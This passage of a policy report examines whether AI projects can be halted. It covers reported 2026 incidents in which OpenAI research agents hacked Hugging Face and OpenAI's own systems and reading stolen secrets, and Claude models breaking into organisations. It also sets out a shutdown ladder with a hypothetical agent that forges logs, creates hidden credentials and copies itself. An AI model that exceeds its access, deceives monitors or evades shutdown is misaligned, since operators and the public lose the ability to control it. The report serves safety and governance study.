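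Most of OpenAI's delay came from being slow to recognize the danger. If the sightings around May 26 count as the first usable warning, OpenAI had 44 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, but took 55 days to understand what was happening. Even an instant decision and shutdown on July 20 would have come 11 days too late. In the invented virus case, staff needed only 10 days to believe a worrying result.

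Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists OpenAI's missed chances to respond earlier. Perhaps no one could have known in May that a few odd messages mattered, but OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June 27 alert is harder to excuse, because staff had correctly identified the test causing the trouble and still let it run. Part of the problem was that different people held different pieces of the evidence. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand its importance when responders dealt with the damage in early July.

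The partial stop of July 5 also failed to last. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), citing a UN scientific panel's brief, recounts that OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed the board, and that the agents made a new board within days of the tests restarting. Two days of repairs had dealt with the weakness staff knew about, but the same models went back to the same kind of test.

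OpenAI took nine days to carry out the final stop, even though it owned the machines and wanted to stop. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work on the model family. But training and use of the main model didn't end until July 25, and one more saved copy turned up on July 29. A government inspector ordering the same stop would presumably find it harder to locate every copy.

Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model that the government had just finished reviewing. It launched publicly on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), the day the intrusion began. The other was a stronger research model, which did most of the hacking. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release that model. A pre-release review, however strict, would therefore not have covered it.

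OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar events. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three previously unrecognized cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Kahn reports that Anthropic then temporarily paused its high-risk tests and some of its reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI was still pausing some model work in late August and had delayed its next main model, Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers on September 3.

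These are rare public examples of frontier companies halting training for safety reasons, and they show that a company can do so whenever it chooses. Both pauses were partial and apparently brief, and no authority ordered either one.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

In all three cases somebody eventually stopped something, which is unusual. Perez also studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near-harms from AI systems in use. He started with the 1,480 incidents recorded up to May 2026, set aside 80 to develop his method, and excluded another 187 in which AI had played only an incidental part. Of the 1,213 that remained, 972 (about 80%) involved no stop.

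Under Perez's strict definition, a company that withdraws a product after the harm is complete has not stopped it. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. By the same definition, Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the July intrusion.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. Without access to each other's answers, they answered three questions about every incident: whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements using rules written in advance, and judged the hard cases himself. The models agreed on 91% of answers to the first question, 80% to the second and 60% to the third. Cohen's kappa,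 which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but the answers about feasibility are clearly the least reliable.

People and institutions were behind most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to an off switch.

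Among the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez found 340 in which someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology to do it. Which of the two was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
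| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational, such as false or defamatory content | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

The pattern also reverses for autonomous systems. The gap was legal in 87% of these cases for tools that only return an answer, but in only 14% for systems that act on their own over many steps. The second figure comes from just 35 incidents. Most of the technical gaps among them involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. These are too few cases to conclude that better laws would do little to stop agents like OpenAI's.

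The legal figure for informational harm depends on how Perez coded deepfakes and other fabricated content. He counted them as legal gaps because victims lacked a remedy that worked across borders. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that no filter can reliably catch such content would move many of these cases to the other column.

The 80% also can't be read as a general failure rate, because the database records only reported failures and misses many systems that people quietly switched off in time. The two models sometimes made the same mistake, too. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the answer for five. The study gives only scattered examples of how quickly systems were stopped, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016. Because the database covers AI systems in use, it contains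 almost no information about halting one that is still in training.

### Two halts in biology

Biologists have twice halted a line of research because of what it might lead to. Those halts resemble stopping an AI project more than product withdrawals do.

The first halt was to research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard about the new technique and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine its risks. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his own experiments after a colleague objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those involving genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those involving animal viruses. As far as anyone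 knows, researchers complied. The halt lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975 replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

The second concerned "gain-of-function" research, here meaning experiments that could make certain viruses deadlier or better at spreading. In late 2011, news came out that two laboratories had altered bird flu so that it spread between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. In the summer of 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu came to light at US government laboratories, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The government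 lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, when it had a new procedure for reviewing proposals.

| Halt | Who stopped | Time from warning to halt | Length of halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The scientists themselves | 13 months | 7 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | US government | About 3 years from the ferret results, or 3 to 4 months from the accidents | 38 months |
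| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic, on government orders | At most 3 days | 19 days |
| OpenAI's research model, 2026 | OpenAI | 60 days, to the end of training | Open-ended |

The biologists were slow by the standards of AI, taking 13 months to get from the first discussion of recombinant DNA to Berg's letter. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI or Anthropic would release about seven main models in that time. But the biologists had time because they were acting on a possible danger, before anyone had been hurt. They also had less to lose, because no company was selling anything made with recombinant DNA in 1974. A pause delayed researchers' work and perhaps lost them the credit for a discovery, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users.

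Berg's letter also proposed a meeting where scientists would decide how to resume, so people who agreed to stop knew roughly how long they would wait and who would set the terms. Anthropic had no such assurance on June 12, and a company that can't tell when a halt will end has a good reason to resist it.

The 2014 pause lasted much longer, but it applied only to federal funding. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could legally carry on, and the National Institutes of Health soon exempted several of the affected projects. A similar funding pause would have little effect on frontier AI companies, which pay for their training runs largely with private money.

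## Can an AI system still be stopped once it is trained?

Anthropic and OpenAI could stop their models in the summer of 2026 because, as far as the public knows, nobody else had the weights. Training a frontier model takes a huge data center, but the trained model is a set of files. Barnett puts the weights of the leading published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Copying that much data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes.

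Running the model takes little hardware too. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights, and two servers with eight chips each could run the model. A training site with 100,000 H100s has enough chips for more than 6,000 such pairs of servers. To prevent all use of the finished model, a government has to be sure that no pair of servers, there or anywhere else, is running a copy. (Companies rarely disclose the size of their unpublished models, so the best ones may need more chips than this.)

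### While the company has every copy

A finished model in storage does nothing, and a company that regrets building one can leave it switched off or delete it. Deletion is worth doing because a deleted file can't be stolen, but it may not reassure anyone else. A large training run produces saved copies and also spreads many instances of the weights across different chips, so inspectors from a rival country could watch a company wipe its disks without learning whether it had hidden another copy. Barnett adds that even a tamper-proof log of the whole run might not be enough, because someone with access to the hardware could try to reconstruct the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer, whom the inspectors need to check, could do this more easily than any outsider.

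An honest company can miss copies too. If its staff find each of *k* copies with probability *p*, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding them all is *p*^*k*. If *p* is 99%, that chance is 61% for 50 copies and 13% for 200. Real searches aren't independent, because many copies are stored in the same place. But a single missed copy, like the one OpenAI overlooked in July, is enough to restore the model.

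Better records might help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a snapshot or a short digital fingerprint of their memory, which holds part of the model's weights. Ideally, each chip would sign its record cryptographically so that nobody could forge one. By the paper's estimate, this is one to five years from being ready. Inspectors could then check a company's account of what it had trained in a monitored data center, but they still couldn't rule out a copy of the weights on a disk elsewhere.

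Barnett proposes that governments monitor how people use chips if a catastrophically dangerous model already exists. Monitors would look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or confirm that chips run only approved models. They would have to cover even small clusters, and governments would also have to watch the developer for signs that the model's weights were being transferred out. Someone may still have copied the weights before monitoring began.

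### When employees use the model

A company that uses a model only internally can stop it without anyone's permission or help, as OpenAI did when it ended its hacking test. But agents at work can cause problems that outlast them. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. (In software, "secrets" are passwords, keys and other credentials.)

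A stolen password is still unsafe after the agent is switched off, so staff have to find out which secrets the agent saw and replace each one. If an agent had used such a password to start a copy of itself on someone else's servers, ending the test would not have stopped that copy.

### When customers use it as a service

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their best models over the internet without handing over the weights, so any of them can withdraw a model by refusing requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A company can also cut off a single customer or add a filter for one kind of request without interrupting other use.

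This is a good reason to think release is not always the last useful checkpoint. If a model turned out to give dangerous medical advice, its maker could withdraw it months after release and prevent most future harm. But withdrawing a model doesn't remove the answers people already have. In the invented case of the dangerous virus, a customer who had saved the design on the first day would still have it after the service closed.

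Some customers don't depend on the developer's servers. In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it can't manipulate its Claude models once the Pentagon has deployed them in classified networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that the company also said it could neither see how the military uses the models nor shut them down. Anthropic had a motive to say this, because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk, arguing that it interfered in military uses of its technology. A hidden off switch would have supported that charge. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, only the Pentagon can stop those copies.

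### When the weights are public or stolen

Once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may download them, and the company cannot recall them. Barnett thinks preventing people from running such a model could become effectively impossible if it fits on a cluster too small to monitor. If the company has shared the weights with only a few organizations, officials might still stop the weights from spreading further, though they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

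Theft is harder for a developer to notice than publication, but a thief may want to keep the model private, which would limit the number of copies.

Controlling chips still helps somewhat at this stage. A thief with 16 chips can do much less with a model than a company with 100,000, so a shortage of chips limits any harm that needs thousands of copies working at once, such as a huge fraud campaign. It would hardly limit the harm in the virus case, because a single copy could design the virus.

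Barnett also considers a system that needs no human accomplice. It would obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut it down. Such a system might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. If it could do such harm, stopping it might be extraordinarily difficult, because no single person or company could switch off every copy.

### Six steps, from monitoring to cutting the power

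*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) sets out the options for stopping an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. The white paper, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, covers only the United States. It arranges the options as a ladder, with the most precise and least costly at the bottom.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
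| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the business running it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or a cloud provider | The system has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control |
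| 4. Shut down the data center | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached, or is itself compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Network companies, internet exchanges and landlords of server space | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid power | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system reaches computers abroad |

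A hypothetical case in the paper shows how the early steps could fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's weights, trains the model further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented servers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments, which it presents as consulting fees. The agent sends the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. It also creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list to cancel. The developer can't shut the agent down because the license gives the developer no control over the firm's version or the rented servers.

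The paper gives a good reason not to treat failures of the five steps before a power cut as independent. A capable system could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the data they rely on, or break into the computers that would carry out the order. Failures that look like separate bad luck could therefore have one cause. If the failures were independent and each step failed one time in five, all five would fail together only once in 3,125 cases, but a shared cause could make that more likely.

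The hypothetical agent is considerably more competent than any in the public record. Step 3 still worked against OpenAI's agents once the company understood what was happening. The ladder is most worrying for systems that run outside the developer's control, and most frontier models don't yet run that way.

### Could officials cut the power?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off an escaped AI system's electricity fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules don't provide for disconnecting an industrial customer suddenly and urgently, or account for a computer causing an emergency thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the system could have copied itself elsewhere by then. The paper describes the courts as the realistic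 route when private companies won't act, and cutting grid power as a weak backstop.

This finding matters most for moderately dangerous systems running in a known place. In an obvious national emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Companies may also obey a doubtful order, as Anthropic did in June. A utility might be more reluctant, since it could be liable for damage to a customer's equipment or to other businesses in the same building. The shutdown bills in Congress would help only partly. As the paper points out, current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and give too little attention to how to stop it.

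Even a lawful order might not turn off the computers, because data centers can keep running on backup power after losing their grid connection, as they did in two recent events that the paper cites. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, says the largest such event it has experienced occurred on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centers detected the voltage change and switched to their own generators without warning, in two waves. Together they had been drawing about 3,800 megawatts, as much as four very large AI sites. PJM also lists transfers of about 1,500 megawatts each in July 2024 and February 2025.

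Federal officials have some emergency powers over electricity, but recent uses have been meant to protect the grid. In January, PJM (2026) told its members that it had requested an order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act that would direct certain customers, including data centers, to run their backup generators if supplies became critically short. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that allows a power company to move large customers onto backup power. Such orders switch data centers from the grid to backup power, so their computers stay on.

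Some future sites may barely need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 59 data centers with plans to generate power on site, using gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. Their combined capacity is about 90 gigawatts. Local opposition and doubts about reliability may stop some of them. For those that go ahead, officials would have to interrupt the fuel supply or shut down the equipment.

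Diesel generators eventually run out of fuel, but an AI system could keep running on a small part of a data center's equipment. If a site has enough diesel for two days at full load, and someone, or the AI system itself, turned off all but 1% of that load, the fuel could last up to 200 days. Officials who can surround a data center and stop its fuel trucks can probably also go inside and switch off the servers, so a power cut adds little unless something keeps them out.

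The paper also accepts that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can restart elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. An agent that already had suitable chips elsewhere might need only minutes to copy itself, far less time than officials took to act against Fable 5.

### What if copies have spread around the world?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organization RAND, examines three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. These options would themselves be disasters, but the analysis assumes an AI system that threatens the survival of the government or of humanity, so ordinary objections about the damage they would cause carry less weight.

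A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics and power lines. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometers, would take roughly 150.

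The pulse might not destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding weakens it tenfold, and large data centers may be similarly well shielded. The explosions could also cripple the electricity supply that people would need to survive and fight back, and they would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could hold at once.

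**Shutting down the internet.** One method is to attack the routing system that directs traffic between networks. This would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Another is to turn off the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But many computers keep local records of addresses, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and an AI system could store the numerical addresses and not need the names.

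Physical disconnection would be slower. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the remaining traffic could still use private links, satellites and connections within countries. The shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks, emergency services and industrial control systems. It would only contain the AI system, so people would still have to find and erase every copy, and organize the search without the internet.

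**Fighting AI with AI.** Vermeer describes two speculative tools. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the hostile system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the hostile system and delete them. The hunter's owners could give it entire data centers, while the hostile system might have to scavenge for chips. But people might not be able to control a hunter independent enough to win. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, although nobody has shown that they would.

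None of these options is a dependable last checkpoint once a dangerous AI system has spread. They may not work, and they could kill many people if they do. Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis matters more than any of them, and that governments that had planned together beforehand could use faster and less destructive local measures.

### Preparing to respond

In less extreme cases, some of the delay comes from poor preparation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, finds that governments and companies have no common way to recognize a loss of control. Companies' safety frameworks also do not clearly define when an incident becomes an emergency. The study recommends that developers write rules for passing warnings upward, practice using them, and prepare flexible ways to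 contain a system quickly. Such rules might have changed how OpenAI's staff handled the June alert.

Governments need to know who or what is attacking before they can choose a response. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. If officials mistook an escaped system for a foreign attack, they could retaliate against an uninvolved country and might lose its help in shutting down copies of the system on its territory.

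*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Preparing for the second kind requires investing in resilience beforehand, so that an AI system has fewer ways to attack. For example, if hospitals and water companies could run for a week without the internet, a hostile system would have less power over them, and governments could disconnect networks with less fear of killing people.

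## What happens to the timetable when AI does the research?

So far, people have made most of the important research decisions in AI projects, and the usual timelines reflect that. AI companies want to hand many of those decisions to their models through automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will do all of this work by 2028. New models could then arrive faster and faster while governments took as long as ever to respond.

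### How the loop works

1. A company sets its best model to work on research: writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next.
2. The company gets more research done than its staff could manage alone.
3. The research turns up better methods, so the company can train a stronger model on the chips it already has.
4. The stronger model takes over more of the research, and the loop starts again.

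Step 3 is the problem for anyone who counts on hardware to slow a project down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, estimated that AI research capacity could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research grows by less than 5%. The 25-fold figure comes from multiplying two trends: the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power companies have for running models grows about 2.5-fold.

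If nobody could get new chips, the factor of 2.5 would disappear, and so would the part of the tenfold gain that comes from larger training runs. Better training methods alone would still give a threefold gain each year, according to the same work, which is much faster than human research grows.

The loop might not speed up, because each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas and the next one may take more work. Suppose each new model makes research *f* times faster, while the next improvement takes *d* times as much research. Each gap between models is then *d*/*f* times as long as the one before.

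Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first gap is 12 months and *d* is 1.4. If *f* is 2, the next three gaps last 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months. If *f* is 1.2, they last 14, 16 and 19 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work. For Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, the key question about an intelligence explosion is whether the loop would accelerate even if the company's compute stayed fixed.

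### Which checkpoints remain?

| Checkpoint | Effect of automated research |
| --- | --- |
| New chips and data centers | A company can do without them for as long as better methods keep improving its models |
| Limits on human researchers | They lose most of their effect, because AI systems can do the restricted work |
| Pre-training | Some advances still need a new run, but post-training can continue without one |
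| Internal use | This becomes the most important checkpoint, because the whole loop takes place here |
| Release | A company could build several generations without releasing any of them |
| Existing data centers | Switching them off still works, because AI researchers need chips to run on |

Limits on researchers might be quite practical as long as humans do the research. Barnett suggests that governments could track the people capable of advancing the frontier and interview them regularly about their work, since there are fairly few of them. A model that could do their jobs would make this far less effective. Such a model could also drive rapid progress through inference alone, on far fewer chips than its training required.

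Barnett adds that companies may be especially tempted to build such a model because its danger is less obvious. A test showing that a model can help design a virus alarms people at once, while one showing that it writes good training code looks like a commercial success.

Governments could still cut the power to a data center, but the company would also be using the site for ordinary business. An AI system that speeds up research also weakens compute thresholds faster.

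### How much has AI sped up research so far?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company published this figure alongside three measurements of the pace of AI development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, and people supervised the work.

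The gain in speed depends on more than the share of the work AI does. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be larger because, in practice, AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude leads mostly easy tasks.

The most careful outside measurement also concerns Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

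METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

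Outsiders can't check the central conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The 80% is the weakest number. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips for experiments. Some of the speed-up would then come from those chips. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which

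software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labor includes both human and AI work. If labor and research compute rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the combined gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI was responsible for less than half. In a twofold speed-up, this would put AI's own contribution at 2^0.44, or about 1.4 times, instead of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times.

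METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but more chips could still have caused it, because a company can use more chips for experiments without using more for its main training runs. The cause matters because a government can restrict chips more easily than good ideas from a model.

Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to interpret. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of the production code. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities.

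*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) explains that by this Kavukcuoglu meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both statements could be true if AI assistance only kept progress from slowing as research got harder. The October report is still better evidence about speed, because it is based on a measurement over time.

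The evidence of acceleration at OpenAI comes from pre-training loss, measured on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

This doesn't show that AI did the research. gw's preferred explanation is that two years of delayed human research arrived at once, which wouldn't require automated researchers. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI used only a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026.

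Broader tests haven't shown the same break. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's possible explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. METR had reviewed this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

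AI progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Nearly two years later, Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research, by the company's estimate. A doubling of the pace therefore does not prove an intelligence explosion. Judging by the 2026 figures, progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, partly because of AI. The evidence for the other companies is weaker.

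### Will a shortage of compute slow the loop?

An AI system can suggest a thousand ideas in an afternoon, but someone still has to test which ones work. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that faster programming mostly moves the bottleneck. Engineers can prepare an experiment in hours instead of days, but then they wait for chips, electricity and clean data.

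If experiments take up a share *w* of a research project's time, the project could go at most 1/*w* times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. For example, if experiments take half the time, the project can at most double in speed.

Greenblatt's formula has no such limit. It assumes extra labor can partly make up for scarce compute, for instance through better-chosen or smaller experiments. The table compares the two approaches for a company whose research compute stays the same.

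| Research labor grows | Speed-up if experiments take half the time | Speed-up on Greenblatt's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 12.6 |

They give similar results for small changes but very different ones for a company with a huge number of AI researchers. Nobody has yet observed such a company, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of judgment. O'Shei mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain in productivity. With research compute unchanged, the formula implies that this gain would produce almost a fourfold speed-up, about twice what METR measured. Either the staff overestimated the gain or fixed compute limits research more than the formula assumes.

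The time that training runs and physical tests take also limits the pace of research. A company can't study the results of a three-month training run until it ends, however good its researchers are. IFP also notes that gains in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier tasks, and that full automation might only keep the present trend going.

Testing and human approval could also slow the loop. If a company required thorough tests and a human decision before each new model could do research, the loop could go no faster than those steps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company in a close race could drop the tests and the approval step whenever it liked, though, while a shortage of chips would take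 time to fix.

Davidson thinks the recent evidence rules out only the most extreme version of the compute argument. On that version, extra labor barely helps unless compute also grows faster, yet Anthropic seems to have sped up without faster growth in training compute. More moderate views are still possible. Compute might limit progress to several times its present pace, or the best new methods might appear only at larger scales of training. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

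AI could also get more out of each experiment. In an Anthropic study, Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. IFP reports that in a separate project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with similar time managed 23%. Both results come from Anthropic, which sells the models, and neither covers the planning of a frontier training run. Still, they suggest that counting experiments is not enough, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them.

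The AI Futures Project takes the most dramatic view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

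The group used several methods to reach its estimate. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, gave a median of February 2027.

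These forecasts deserve some caution. Less than three months earlier, that much acceleration had a less than 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the group's model, and the group admits it isn't sure why the model was wrong. The new dates also depend heavily on data from Anthropic and on METR's 80% figure. Tadepalli's correction would cut AI's contribution from 1.7 times to about 1.4 times. A simple METR model cited by IFP projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, five years later than the group's date, though full automation is a stricter standard than preferring AI researchers to human ones.

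The loop can cause trouble even if it doesn't accelerate. In an earlier version of his post, Davidson estimated that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even without an explosion, and wrote that "we can't handle that."

A government could slow the loop by controlling whatever limits its speed. Tadepalli favors rules that restrict the compute used for research. How well such rules would work depends on the same dispute about how much compute limits research. If compute is a strict bottleneck, halving it halves the pace of research. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving it slows progress by only 27%, and a government would have to take away 79% of a company's research compute to cancel a twofold speed-up.

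Such a rule would also need inspectors who can tell research from work done for customers inside the same data center. Even cooperative inspection has run into limits. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway.

### What if stopping takes six months?

The next table shows the danger of automated research by keeping response time fixed while major models, each a large advance on the last, arrive faster. The six-month response time and the three gaps between models are assumptions, not forecasts. Six months is much longer than the 41 days in the virus case because it includes time for several governments to agree on a stop. In the table, the warning comes on the day a company finishes a major model.

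| Gap between major models | Major models finished before the stop takes effect | Longest response that still prevents the next one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | None | Just under 24 months |
| 6 months | One, on the day the stop takes effect | Just under 6 months |
| 2 months | Three, the last on that same day | Just under 2 months |

If officials need six months to study and debate a model, a 24-month gap between generations would leave them 18 months to spare. With a two-month gap, the model would be three generations out of date by the time they finished. Safeguards designed for it might not work on its successors, and a stop would have to cover abilities nobody had noticed when the discussion began.

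The third row is still based on a steady pace. If each gap were 30% shorter than the last, starting at two months, the company would finish six major models in the same six months and a seventh about four days after that period ended. No real project could keep this up for long, because eventually even a small training run would take longer than the gap. But the example shows why a plan based on the current pace could fail quite suddenly.

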